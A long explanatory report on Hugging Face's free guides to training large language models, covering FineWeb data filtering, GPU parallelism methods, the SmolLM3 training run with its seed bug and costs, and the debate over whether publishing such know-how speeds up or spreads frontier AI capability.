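# Hugging Face's open training guides and the worry that they spread frontier AI capability

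## What Hugging Face published and why it is disputed

Hugging Face, a company based in the United States and France, runs an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. It also trains its own models, and between June 2024 and October 2025 it published three long, free guides to training large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The guides cover work that commercial developers mostly keep private, from cleaning the training text to fixing a training run that has gone wrong. Hugging Face holds that this knowledge should not be limited to a handful of laboratories. The worry is that the guides help more organisations build powerful AI, or help someone build it sooner, before anybody knows how to make it safe.

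### What it takes to train a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are useless, and training improves them through repetition. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* divides each repetition into three steps. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions for a batch of text. The backward pass calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error in those predictions, and the optimization step adjusts all the parameters to reduce that error. Recent training runs typically use batches of 4 to 60 million tokens. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained on 14 trillion tokens in batches of about 60 million, which took about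 230,000 repetitions.

Developers call this long first stage pretraining. Shorter stages follow, and they turn a predictor of web text into something that answers questions. The cost of pretraining depends on the size of the model and the amount of text. Each token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter on the forward pass and four on the backward pass, so

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

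Hugging Face's latest guide centres on SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters that was trained on 11 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 2 × 10²³ operations.

A developer needs text, graphics processors (GPUs) and skilled people to train a model, and having one of these does little to supply the others. Text is now the easiest to get. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, released 15 trillion tokens of web text that anyone can download, which they estimate is enough for a model of more than 500 billion parameters. But training a model of that size on all of it would take about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, over two hundred times the compute used for SmolLM3.

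Besides being expensive, GPUs are hard to use together efficiently. Training a model of 70 billion parameters takes about 1,120 gigabytes of memory for the parameters and the values used to update them. An H100, a common Nvidia training chip, has 80 gigabytes, so at least 14 chips must share the model before any text goes in. One way to share it is tensor parallelism, which splits the matrices inside each layer across several GPUs. The GPUs must then keep exchanging results, and if they are arranged badly, they spend much of their time waiting for one another.

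Knowing which arrangement works well is an example of training know-how, the practical knowledge a team needs to train a model well. Published papers record some of it. Much of the rest comes from ablations, small test runs in which a team changes one thing in the setup and measures the effect. Ablations use GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour), so a team that can read someone else's results saves compute as well as time. Know-how can therefore replace some compute, but a team with a guide still needs a cluster to train its model.

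### The three guides

FineWeb came first, in June 2024. Penedo and seven co-authors published the dataset with the software that produced it, all their test models, and a report on how they chose each filter. They wanted to give outsiders a good pretraining dataset and show how to make one. In 2025, FineWeb2 adapted the method to other languages.

The Ultra-Scale Playbook, published in February 2025, explains how to scale training from one GPU to thousands. According to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*, the playbook took more than six months to produce and came with two code libraries, one for teaching and one for production use. Hugging Face presented it as the second part of a trilogy and told readers they would still be missing the "secret sauce" of mixing data and choosing an architecture.

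That third part is Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, dated 30 October 2025. It follows the SmolLM3 project from the decision to train a model to the finished product, including the dead ends. Loubna Ben Allal, who had also worked on FineWeb, announced it on X as everything the team had learned in about four years. Gold reproduced the post in *The Smol Training Playbook Comprehensive LLM Guide*. Hugging Face has since revised the playbook, whose list of recommended starting models now dates from early 2026. The company counts a separate guide to evaluating models as part of the same series, and calls the Smol playbook the last of its long guides.

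In December 2025, Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025) introduced a package of instructions and scripts for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude can use it to choose a GPU that suits the size of a model, submit the training job and monitor its progress, so the user no longer has to read the guide. The package is for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, which is much cheaper than pretraining.

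### Why the company publishes

Hugging Face traces its motive to GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020. Nobody seemed to be building an open alternative, and Hugging Face feared that the knowledge would stay within a few industry laboratories. It launched the BigScience workshop, whose contributors spent a year building the software and collecting the text for a model of similar size. The resulting model, BLOOM, came out in 2022 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters.

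Hugging Face did not consider open weights enough, because a developer can release a model without explaining how it was made. Penedo and colleagues pointed to Llama 3, whose parameters Meta had released without the training data, and wrote that developers often treat their methods of selecting data as "closely guarded trade secrets". Hugging Face's Ultra-Scale Playbook says that anyone can download the latest models and read the technical reports, but that the knowledge of how to coordinate GPUs is scattered across disconnected papers and "often private codebases". In a statement quoted by The Decoder, co-founder Thomas Wolf said that teaching everyone to build AI would always be the largest factor in democratizing it.

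The chief executive, Clément Delangue, went further when he launched the Ultra-Scale Playbook on X, writing, "Every tech company can and should train their own deepseek R1, Llama or GPT5" (post reproduced by Gold in *Research Notes*). He has since told Turing Post that the number of people who can build AI could grow from a few million at most to tens of millions, perhaps a hundred million. He said he hoped every software engineer might eventually be able to train models instead of relying only on closed services.

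The company's own engineers are more cautious. In the first chapter of the Smol playbook, they warn that readers may not need to train a model at all, and that many projects failed because someone trained a model nobody needed. They recommend spending a few days with an existing open model first. A few pages later, though, they estimate that two or three people with enough compute could now pretrain a model like Llama 3. If that is right, having few staff does little to stop a group from training such a model, and what those people know matters a great deal.

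Hugging Face set out its policy case in 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked for comments on open-weight models. Hugging Face replied that cost and trade secrets were unlikely to keep the best models exclusive to their current developers. It cited BLOOM and Meta's OPT, which had followed GPT-3, and a competitive model that the software company Databricks had reportedly trained for $10 million, far less than the early closed models had cost.

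The claim that trade secrets do not hold is somewhat hard to reconcile with the fear in 2020 that a few laboratories would lock the knowledge away. If trade secrets do not hold, those laboratories could not have kept the knowledge to themselves for long, and the guides do little good or harm. The two positions are compatible only if secrecy fails because somebody works to break it. BLOOM fits that reading, since Hugging Face launched the project to break that secrecy. But then publication does make a difference, and the company cannot also dismiss the risks by arguing that everyone would have learned the methods anyway.

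The NTIA response discusses those risks mostly in terms of finished models. Hugging Face argued that releasing training data usually reduces risk, because outsiders can then find a model's flaws. That argument supports documenting an existing model, but it doesn't address what readers might train using the documentation. Hugging Face also listed conditions under which existing models make threats worse, including that malicious actors cannot build a tailored model themselves. By that reasoning, the ability to train models also affects risk.

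### The argument against publishing

No prominent critic appears to have singled out these guides. The worry is a general argument about publishing AI research, applied to the guides, and it depends on four claims all being true: that training know-how is scarce, that the guides pass it to people who lacked it, that some of those people have enough compute to build stronger models than they otherwise would have, and that stronger models in their hands make serious harm more likely.

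Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer the most useful tools for testing the chain. They ask whether a publication helps people who want to misuse a technology more than it helps people who want to prevent misuse. The answer depends partly on what they call counterfactual possession, meaning whether the attacker would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or from someone else. It also depends on whether the attacker can absorb and apply the knowledge, which may take money and skills that no publication provides. Together, these factors imply that a publication is most helpful to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not capable enough to have found it themselves.

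For a guide to large-scale training, the leading laboratories are above that zone and a hobbyist with one GPU is below it. The zone contains organisations that have money for a cluster but no experienced team, such as a mid-sized company, a university or a government that has just bought its first few thousand GPUs. Most of them are presumably harmless. Shevlane and Dafoe expect code to be especially useful to less capable actors, so the zone is wider for software than for ideas. Hugging Face publishes its code along with its findings.

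The benefit to defenders is harder to judge. Knowledge of a software flaw helps defenders a lot because they can usually patch it within weeks, whereas a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons. A guide to splitting matrices across GPUs resembles neither case. It contains no attack, and it helps defenders mainly by letting safety researchers outside the big companies train models and study the results. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would be bad for security in a significant fraction of AI research. They were considering misuses such as fake text and voice imitation, and they deliberately excluded the wider benefits of open science.

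Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common defence that publishing does no harm because another group would soon publish the same thing. They argue that researchers should ask which decision should apply across the whole field, since otherwise every group can use the others as an excuse.

Some people in AI safety take a stricter view and would keep nearly all AI research among trusted colleagues. They argue that safety work has to finish before someone builds a dangerously capable system, and that because many more people work on capability than on safety, a finding useful to both groups mostly speeds up capability work. They also think repeating public material can do harm, because collecting and explaining it brings it to people who would not have looked for it. This point applies fairly well to the Hugging Face guides, since much of their value lies in gathering scattered methods into one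 place.

A frequent reply is that ideas for improving AI are plentiful and mostly wrong, so what is scarce is knowledge of which ones work. This is a strong defence of loose speculation on a web forum, but a weaker defence of a guide whose authors tested ideas and reported which ones worked.

Training guides are also harder to control than trained models. Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation on how AI researchers share their work, observed that trained models circulate as if they were scientific findings, although they are also tools that strangers can use. Because a model is a tool, its developer can keep it on a server, let people use it from there, and cut off anyone who abuses it. A training guide can't be shared under such controls because it is only information, and the publisher cannot take it back once people have copied it.

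### A faster frontier, or more builders

The argument against publishing has two versions, which need different evidence. In the acceleration version, the guides speed up the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day and the few developers that make them, and so bring forward the date at which anyone first builds a dangerously capable system. In the proliferation version, the guides may not change that date, but they increase the number of other organisations that reach the same capability over the following few years. This is a form of capability diffusion, the spread of an ability from the first developers to others. For example, the guides could help more organisations build a model that can coach a novice through making a biological weapon, even if the leading laboratories would have built one in the same year without them.

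Acceleration is harder to argue. To speed up frontier developers directly, the guides would have to contain something those developers don't know, and they have already trained many models far larger than SmolLM3. The Decoder described their hands-on experience as so valuable that competitors make substantial offers to the employees who have it. Less directly, the guides might train engineers whom frontier laboratories later hire, or help followers get close enough that the leaders speed up. One good trick could also matter, since even a small gain in compute efficiency (the capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute) is worth a lot to whoever spends the most. Each of these routes adds a step to the argument that needs its own evidence.

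The proliferation worry requires only that followers lack the know-how, which is easier to believe, but it may fail for other reasons. Compute may be the main obstacle, in which case the guides mostly teach people who cannot act on them. Or followers may have no reason to train a model from scratch, because they can download an open-weight model of the same level. Most developers build on existing models in this way. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) counts 160,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen alone. A malicious actor would also usually find it cheaper to alter an existing model than to pretrain a new one.

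This second weak point depends on developers continuing to release strong models. According to the same commentary, OpenAI released an open-weight model in August 2025, two days before the more capable GPT-5, which it kept closed, and Meta had suggested it might hold back its most advanced systems. As the gap between open and closed models widens, knowing how to train a model becomes more useful to everyone outside the companies that keep theirs closed, so restrictions on open weights would make the guides matter more.

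Both versions also assume the final link, that more or earlier builders mean more danger. Hugging Face's leadership disputes this. *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing, and the Future* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) discusses new government limits on frontier models, and in it Delangue maintains that the industry needs competition, not consolidation. The AI Frontiers commentary warns of "digital feudalism", in which everyone rents capable AI from a few firms. On the other hand, every additional builder is another chance for somebody to be careless, and Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their framework covers negligent users as well as malicious ones. Much of the disagreement is over whether to fear a few powerful developers more than the least careful of many.

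### Proposals to restrict publication

Attempts to limit what AI researchers share have so far focused on models. In 2019 OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages, citing the risk of misuse. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile. Shevlane, who interviewed people in the field between 2019 and 2021, found that such efforts had made slow progress and met resistance from other researchers.

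Later proposals have the same target. The AI Frontiers commentary lists bills in the US Congress that would license frontier models for open release only if they are low-risk, lobbying by OpenAI and Anthropic for developer licensing and export controls, and calls from researchers for an enforced delay between closed and open models. The commentary opposes all of these measures, arguing that restrictions should wait for confident evidence of serious risk.

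Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, address training methods more directly in a set of measures for slowing or stopping AI development. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the measures in the newsletter Import AI. One is to make "algorithmic secrets" and the parameters of trained models hard to steal. This implies that methods are worth guarding, but the measure covers only theft, so it would not apply to a company that chooses to give its methods away.

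## Controlled experiments: FineWeb and the Ultra-Scale Playbook

The first two guides, FineWeb and the Ultra-Scale Playbook, rest mostly on controlled experiments. For FineWeb, the Hugging Face team cleaned web text in different ways, trained small models on the results, and compared the models' scores on standard tests. For the Ultra-Scale Playbook, the team tried different ways of dividing a model among GPUs and measured speed and memory use.

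### From web pages to training text

FineWeb starts from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied web pages since 2007 and releases a new snapshot every month or two. The April 2024 snapshot contains 2.7 billion pages. Penedo and colleagues processed 96 snapshots and used ablations to choose the processing steps.

Each ablation model had 1.71 billion parameters. Most trained on about 28 billion tokens, which takes roughly 3 × 10²⁰ operations, about 1/700 of the compute used for SmolLM3. For every version of the data, the team trained two models on different random samples and averaged their scores, so that the result would depend less on the choice of sample. The scores came from eight multiple-choice benchmarks covering common sense, science and general knowledge. The team chose benchmarks on which even models this small scored above chance, improved steadily during training and varied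 little between runs. It repeated the more important comparisons on 350 billion tokens. In total it trained over 70 models and used about 80,000 GPU-hours, or about a week on a cluster of 512 GPUs.

The first step is to extract text from the pages. Common Crawl offers a ready-made plain-text version, but it keeps a lot of menus and other boilerplate, so the team ran an open-source extraction tool on the raw pages instead. According to *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's long report accompanying the dataset, this produced about 200 billion tokens from one 2019 snapshot, compared with 254 billion in the ready-made version. The model trained on the smaller set did better. Extraction is one of the most expensive steps, so Hugging Face suggests that teams on a low budget could reasonably use the ready-made text.

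The pipeline then applies basic filtering, which blocks adult sites, keeps pages that a classifier rates as English, and drops pages with too much repetition or other signs of low quality. About 36 trillion tokens remained after this step.

The pipeline then removes duplicates, since the web is full of mirrors and templated pages. It uses MinHash, a method that turns the five-word sequences in each page into 112 numerical fingerprints, arranged in 14 groups of 8. If two pages match on all eight fingerprints in any group, the program treats them as duplicates. For two pages with similarity s, the chance of a match is

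1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴,

which is 56% for pages that are 70% similar and 98.8% for pages that are 85% similar.

The team assumed that removing more duplicates would always help, so it began by comparing every snapshot with all the newer ones. This cut the data to 4 trillion tokens and removed as much as 90% of the oldest snapshots. But models trained on the result were hardly better than models trained on data with the duplicates left in. To find out why, the team took a snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the text it had kept and another on the text it had discarded, after removing duplicates within the discarded text. The discarded text produced the better model. When the team read samples, it found more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages in the text it had kept.

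The team then removed duplicates only within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens. Models trained on a sample of these matched models trained on RefinedWeb, an earlier public dataset that the team was using as its standard. Hugging Face suggests that most of the benefit of removing duplicates comes from deleting huge clusters of near-identical pages. A page that appears in several snapshots may be a decent one that stayed online, while a page that never reappears is more likely to be junk. This explanation is still a hypothesis, but the result is useful without it, because a team that removed duplicates across all snapshots would have discarded another 16 trillion tokens for almost no gain.

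The failed attempt also helped the team find better filters. The team now had a good and a bad version of the same snapshot, so it compared them on more than 50 statistics and looked for thresholds that separated the two. It tested 16 candidate filters and kept three, one of which removes pages where no more than 12% of lines end in punctuation. Together the three removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. That figure probably slightly overstates the improvement, because the team chose the filters using the same benchmarks that measured it, although the filters also helped in a longer run. With these filters and several borrowed from C4, an older Google dataset, FineWeb came to 15 trillion tokens.

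Hugging Face trained another 192 models, two for each snapshot, and found that some snapshots produced much worse models than others. It checked for changes in the most common sites and for leaked benchmark questions, but neither explained the gap.

### FineWeb-Edu and FineWeb2

FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb chosen for educational value. Penedo and colleagues used Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, to rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. Their instructions focused on school-level knowledge, because otherwise the model tended to favour highly technical pages. Running a 70-billion-parameter model over all of FineWeb would have been far too expensive, so they trained a small classifier to predict its ratings and ran that instead, which took 6,000 GPU-hours. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 removed 92% of FineWeb and left 1.3 trillion tokens.

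In the 350-billion-token test, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, while the model trained on ordinary FineWeb scored 33%. Guessing gives 25%, so both models were still very weak. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%. FineWeb-Edu also matched the MMLU score of Matrix, the next-best open dataset on that test, with almost a tenth of the tokens. A stricter filtering threshold improved the knowledge scores further but made the models clearly worse at HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense, so the best filter depends on what the developer wants the model to do.

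FineWeb-Edu probably comes closer than anything else in the first two guides to publishing a trade secret. Meta and Microsoft had both said that they filtered the training text for Llama 3 and Phi-3 in a similar way, but neither had released its classifier or the filtered data. Hugging Face published its own classifier and data, along with the instructions it gave Llama 3 for rating text. It could do so partly because Meta had released a model good enough to do the rating.

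FineWeb2, the multilingual version, covers more than 1,800 languages and scripts, according to Hugging Face's *FineWeb datasets* page.

### Why a large model does not fit on one GPU

The Ultra-Scale Playbook explains how to train on all that text. Hugging Face organises it around three constraints: everything needed for a training step has to fit in memory, the GPUs should spend most of their time computing, and they should wait as little as possible for data from one another. Easing one constraint usually makes another harder to meet.

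Memory is the hard limit. Most developers train in mixed precision, which means that the GPU does most of its arithmetic with 2-byte numbers and keeps more exact 4-byte copies where rounding errors would build up. Each parameter then needs:

- 2 bytes for its value
- 2 bytes for its gradient, the estimate of how changing it would affect the error
- 4 bytes for the exact copy of its value
- 8 bytes for two running averages that the optimizer uses to set the size of each update

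That makes 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model. Hugging Face's own training software also keeps an exact copy of the gradients, which raises the total to 1,400 GB and the minimum number of 80 GB GPUs from fourteen to eighteen.

Training needs further memory for activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, which the backward pass uses again. Hugging Face gives their size in bytes as

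L · seq · bs · h · (34 + 5 · heads · seq / h),

where L is the number of layers, seq the number of tokens in each sequence, bs the number of sequences and h the quantity of numbers that represent each token inside the model. The heads are parallel units in each layer that compare every token with the others.

The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama has 80 layers, an h of 8,192 and 64 heads. For a single sequence of 4,096 tokens, the term in brackets is 34 + 160 = 194, and the activations take about 520 GB. Doubling the sequence to 8,192 tokens increases them to about 1,900 GB, more than the parameters, gradients and optimizer values combined. They grow this fast because the number of comparisons between tokens rises with the square of the sequence length.

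### What each remedy saves and costs

Recomputation saves memory by discarding most activations and calculating them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds about 30% to the compute, roughly as expected, since that pass accounts for two of the six operations per parameter and token. Repeating only the comparisons between tokens adds much less compute. FlashAttention, which most developers now use for this part of the model, does this automatically. In the Llama example, it removes the 160 from the brackets and shrinks the activations from 520 GB to about 91 GB.

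Gradient accumulation splits a batch into micro-batches, processes them one after another and adds up their gradients before updating the parameters. Memory use then depends on the size of the micro-batch instead of the whole batch, but each update takes longer.

Data parallelism processes the micro-batches at the same time on different GPUs. Each GPU holds a copy of the model, and the GPUs average their gradients before each update. If a batch has 1,024 sequences and each GPU has room for two, a cluster of 128 GPUs needs four rounds per update, and a cluster of 512 needs one. The GPUs can exchange gradients for some layers while they are still calculating others, so the exchange adds little time on smaller clusters. Beyond roughly 512 GPUs, the exchange takes too long to overlap fully with the calculation, and training slows down.

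Plain data parallelism stores the same 16 bytes per parameter on every GPU. ZeRO, a method from Microsoft's DeepSpeed project, removes this duplication in three stages. Stage 1 divides the optimizer's values and the exact parameter copies among the GPUs, stage 2 also divides the gradients, and stage 3 also divides the parameters. For a 70-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs, stage 1 reduces the memory per GPU from 1,120 GB to about 293 GB, stage 2 to 155 GB and stage 3 to 17.5 GB, so only stage 3 fits on an 80 GB chip. In stage 3, each GPU has to fetch the missing parameters whenever it reaches a new layer, which increases communication by half. ZeRO doesn't reduce the memory used by activations, because each GPU processes different text.

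Tensor parallelism reduces activation memory, but the GPUs must combine their partial results several times per layer and can't easily do other work in the meantime. The connections between the eight GPUs in one server are fast enough to make this tolerable. When Hugging Face spread a layer over sixteen GPUs in two servers, performance typically fell by around 43%.

Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a block of consecutive layers, so the GPUs only pass activations from one block to the next. The problem is idle time, because later GPUs have to wait for earlier ones. With p blocks and m micro-batches, the idle time as a share of useful time is

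(p − 1) / m.

With eight blocks and eight micro-batches, GPUs sit idle for 88% as long as they spend working, while 32 micro-batches bring this down to 22%. Going from one server to two reduced performance by only 14% in Hugging Face's test, but that test used few micro-batches, so the GPUs were already idle much of the time. More elaborate schedules fill the idle time with other work. DeepSeek developed one that nearly eliminates idle time, but Hugging Face considered it too complex to show in code.

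Two other methods suit particular kinds of model. Context parallelism splits very long sequences, of about 128,000 tokens or more, among GPUs, which pass the data needed to compare tokens from one to the next in a ring. Expert parallelism is for models that send each token through only a few of many specialised blocks, called experts. It puts the experts on different GPUs, which adds traffic because tokens must be sent to them and back. DeepSeek limited that traffic by sending each token to at most four servers.

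### The benchmark on 512 GPUs

These methods can be combined in thousands of ways, and theory alone is not enough to find the fastest. Hugging Face therefore ran over 4,100 experiments on clusters of 8 to 512 H100 GPUs, with models of up to 80 billion parameters. It measured utilization in each experiment, which is the share of the chips' theoretical speed used for necessary calculations.

The Ultra-Scale Playbook's *Finding the Best Training Configuration* chapter reports three main results. First, efficiency fell as the number of servers grew, especially for small models, which give each GPU too little work between exchanges. Second, large models on few servers either did not fit or ran slowly because memory was nearly full. For example, an 80-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs fills half of their memory before any activations are stored. Third, tensor parallelism was initially faster than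 pipeline parallelism, but the order reversed after the team improved its pipeline code, and the team expected it to reverse again once it had improved the tensor code. The benchmark results therefore depend on the state of Hugging Face's code at the time as much as on the methods themselves.

The batch size also limits how far the results apply. Every experiment used batches of 1 million tokens, or about 250 sequences of 4,096 tokens each. On the largest cluster, with 512 GPUs, that is less than one sequence per GPU, so pure data parallelism was impossible. Recent training runs use batches at least four times as large, and small models would probably scale better with those. Hugging Face names the batch limit as one reason the small models performed poorly.

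The chapter turns these results into starting points. For models under 10 billion parameters, one method across eight GPUs is enough. For models between 10 and 100 billion, it suggests either ZeRO stage 3 alone or tensor parallelism within each server combined with pipeline parallelism or ZeRO stage 3. Above 1,024 GPUs, it suggests combining tensor, pipeline and data parallelism, though the benchmark stopped at 512 GPUs.

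Results from another cluster support the general pattern but not the exact numbers. The Kempner Institute, an AI research centre at Harvard, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four H200 GPUs and got 53.8% utilization with PyTorch's version of ZeRO stage 3, against 34.7% with tensor parallelism. The better layout did 55% more training on the same hardware. The steepest drop again came when going from one server to two, but this was between four and eight GPUs because the institute's servers hold four GPUs each. A reader of the playbook would have expected the drop but would still have needed a test to find where it occurred.

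### What was already public

Almost every method in the playbook came from earlier publications, which Hugging Face credits. The activation formula and tensor parallelism come from Nvidia, the ring method and FlashAttention from academic research, and the methods that nearly eliminate idle time from Sea AI Lab and DeepSeek. Large comparisons of layouts had also been done before. In slides about a 2021 paper, Deepak Narayanan showed how the schedule and batch size change the speed of a 175-billion-parameter model on 96 GPUs, and described the same problem of choosing among combinations. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts* (2023) reports a systematic test on up to 256 GPUs and models of up to 65 billion parameters. Nvidia also gives recommendations in its *Parallelism Strategy Selection Skill*. For models of 10 to 70 billion parameters, it suggests combining tensor parallelism across four to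 eight GPUs with two to four pipeline blocks and data parallelism, which is close to one of Hugging Face's options.

Hugging Face collected existing methods, explained them in one sequence, provided working code and tested the combinations on a larger scale. This probably saves a new team weeks of reading and some failed runs, but a competent team could have assembled most of it from public sources. FineWeb also took its duplicate detection and many of its filters from earlier datasets, but it contributed more new work, including the result on removing duplicates across snapshots and the public test of educational filtering.

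The experiments are good evidence about the choices they compared. A reader can be fairly confident that FineWeb-Edu is better than FineWeb for teaching a small model school science, and that tensor parallelism should stay inside one server. The evidence is weaker for setups less like those tested, and Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that larger ablations would have been more reliable. None of the experiments measured what people can do after reading the guides. That would require comparing teams with and without the guides, given the same compute.

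A cluster's computing power limits what better layouts can achieve. A cluster of 512 H100s running at 40% utilization would need about seven years to train a 500-billion-parameter model on all of FineWeb. Even at 100% utilization, which no real cluster reaches, it would need almost three years.

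## A case report: how SmolLM3 was trained and what went wrong

The first two guides are based on experiments that each answer a narrow question, while *The Smol Training Playbook* records one training run and its complications, much like a medical case report. Hugging Face trained the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 on 384 H100 GPUs for nearly a month. The playbook shows what can stop an experienced team and what the team needed to recover, though a single run can't show how often such problems occur.

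### A proven design, changed one step at a time

Hugging Face wanted a model that would run on a phone and still handle several languages, mathematics, code and long documents, and it had about three months. It started from the architecture of its previous model, SmolLM2. Most developers also start from an existing design. The first Qwen models, for example, built on Llama's architecture, and Kimi K2 built on DeepSeek-V3's. An established design includes years of other people's fixes for problems that a team starting from scratch would have to rediscover.

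The team's rule was to change nothing without a test. A change had to improve the model or bring another benefit, such as lower memory use, without doing much harm. The team tested changes one at a time so it could tell which ones made a difference, and added each successful change to the baseline for the next test. It ran more than 100 ablations. Many trained a model of about 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens, which takes a day and a half on eight H100s. When the answer might depend on the model's size, the team trained the full 3-billion-parameter model on 50 to 100 billion tokens, at most 1% of the final run.

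One ablation tested whether the model needed separate embedding tables to convert tokens into numbers at its input and back again at its output. A 1.2-billion-parameter model with one shared table did as well on nearly every benchmark as a 1.46-billion-parameter model with two, so the team kept a single table in SmolLM3.

In Hugging Face's experience, a change that hurts a small training run will also hurt a large one, but a change that helps a small run needs a longer test to confirm that it works. For example, the team compared AdamW, the standard algorithm for updating parameters, with a newer one called Muon. A well-tuned Muon reached a lower error at 1 billion parameters, but at 3 billion it more often made training diverge, meaning that the error rose sharply and did not recover, so the team stayed with AdamW.

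### Choosing the text

For English web pages, the SmolLM3 team combined FineWeb-Edu with DCLM, another open dataset. FineWeb-Edu helps a model with science and school knowledge, while DCLM helps with common sense. The team tested five ratios, from 20/80 to 80/20, training the full-size model on 100 billion tokens for each. The 50/50 and 60/40 mixes gave the best balance, and the team chose 50/50.

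After similar tests, the team made 12% of the training text multilingual, which improved the model's performance in other languages without lowering its English scores. A much larger share would have meant repeating more text, because the team had only 628 billion tokens in other languages, compared with 5.1 trillion in English.

When the SmolLM3 team made computer code 25% of the training mixture, scores on English benchmarks fell significantly, even though a 2024 paper had recommended that share to improve general reasoning as well as coding. At 10%, code neither helped nor hurt those scores, and the team included it because they wanted a model that could program. Readers training a model of a different size or for a different purpose likewise can't assume that the playbook's own numbers, such as 12% or 50/50, are right for them.

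The mixture also changed during training. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), the post that announced the model, 85% of the text in the first 8 trillion tokens came from the web, 12% was code and 3% was mathematics. Over the last 1.1 trillion, the shares were 63%, 24% and 13%. The team saved its best code and mathematics for the end because the last text a model is trained on strongly influences its behavior. To choose that text, the team took a copy of the model after about 7 trillion tokens and trained it on candidate mixtures for another 50 billion.

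### Three failures in the data supply

Within hours of the launch, training slowed sharply. The slowdowns coincided with delays in reading from disk. The team had put its 24 terabytes of training text on storage shared with other teams. That storage was nearly full and had begun moving files to a slower remote store, so the GPUs had to wait while the files came back. The team copied the whole dataset to every server's local drives. Replacing a failed server would then require an hour and a half of copying, so the team also kept a spare with the data already on it.

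The slowdowns continued. They also appeared on each server the team tested alone, which ruled out faulty hardware. The remaining difference from the ablations was the length of the run, and cutting it from about 3 million steps to 32,000 made the slowdowns smaller. The cause was the data loader, the program that feeds text to the GPUs. It built an index that grew with the number of steps and took up more and more memory. The ablations had been too short to reveal this. The team switched to the loader it had used for SmolLM2.

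With the new loader, the error became noisier. One team member remembered an old bug, which gave the team an idea of where to look. The loader was reading the pieces of each document in order, so one long, low-quality file of code could fill an entire batch. Rewriting the loader would have used up reserved cluster time, so the team spent about an hour shuffling the pieces on disk instead, then launched the run again.

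### The random-seed bug

Training looked normal for two days. At about 1 trillion tokens, the team compared SmolLM3's benchmark scores with those of SmolLM2 at the same point in its training, and found that SmolLM3 was doing worse despite having nearly twice as many parameters and better data. The error was still falling smoothly, so the team couldn't see the problem from the usual training curve.

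The team had already tested its changes to the architecture and the data, which left the training software. The most obvious difference there was that SmolLM3 used tensor parallelism to split each layer across two GPUs, while SmolLM2 had fitted on one. To test whether this was the cause, the team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without tensor parallelism, using the same data and settings. The version with tensor parallelism had a higher error and lower scores.

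The team then compared the weights of the two models and found the mistake. A model's weights start as random numbers, which a program generates from a starting value called a seed. The same seed always produces the same sequence. The software gave both GPUs the same seed, so the two parts of each split layer began with correlated values instead of independent ones. Parts of a network that start out alike tend to learn similar things, which wastes some of the model's capacity, so SmolLM3 learned less efficiently than it should have.

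The team fixed the bug by adding each GPU's number to the seed, which took a few lines of code. Models trained with and without tensor parallelism then matched. Finding and fixing the bug took less than a day after the team noticed the poor scores, but the team discarded the first trillion tokens of training and started again because it expected that continuing would produce a model about as good as SmolLM2 at almost twice the cost.

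More ablations of the same kind would probably not have caught the bug. The ablations at 3 billion parameters all used tensor parallelism, so the mistake affected both sides of every comparison, and the results looked reasonable. The team needed a reference from outside the experiment and had one because it had kept SmolLM2's intermediate versions. The bug may also have distorted an earlier decision, since Hugging Face suspects, but has not confirmed, that it contributed to Muon's failures at 3 billion parameters.

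This is the playbook's clearest example of training know-how that polished papers leave out. The July 2025 announcement omitted the restart and the bug, although Hugging Face presented it as a full methodology that would save others months of reverse engineering. It gave the architecture, data proportions and training settings, but a reader could have copied every setting and still made the same mistake, especially with Nanotron, the open training library in which the bug occurred. The playbook described both the restart and the bug three months later. The method of diagnosis is probably its most transferable lesson, since the next team is likely to have a different bug.

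### What the project cost

Hugging Face lists the GPU time for pretraining, including the failures. The last column below converts it to dollars at $2.35 per GPU-hour, which the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis reports as the March 2026 price of an H100 on a one-year contract (*The Great GPU Shortage*, 2026).

| Phase | GPUs | Days | GPU-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run, including downtime | 384 | 30 | 276,480 | $650,000 |
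| Ablations before the run | 192 | 15 | 69,120 | $162,000 |
| Ablations during the run | 192 | 10 | 46,080 | $108,000 |
| Restart and debugging | 384, then 192 | 3, then 4 | 46,080 | $108,000 |
| Total | | | 437,760 | $1.03 million |

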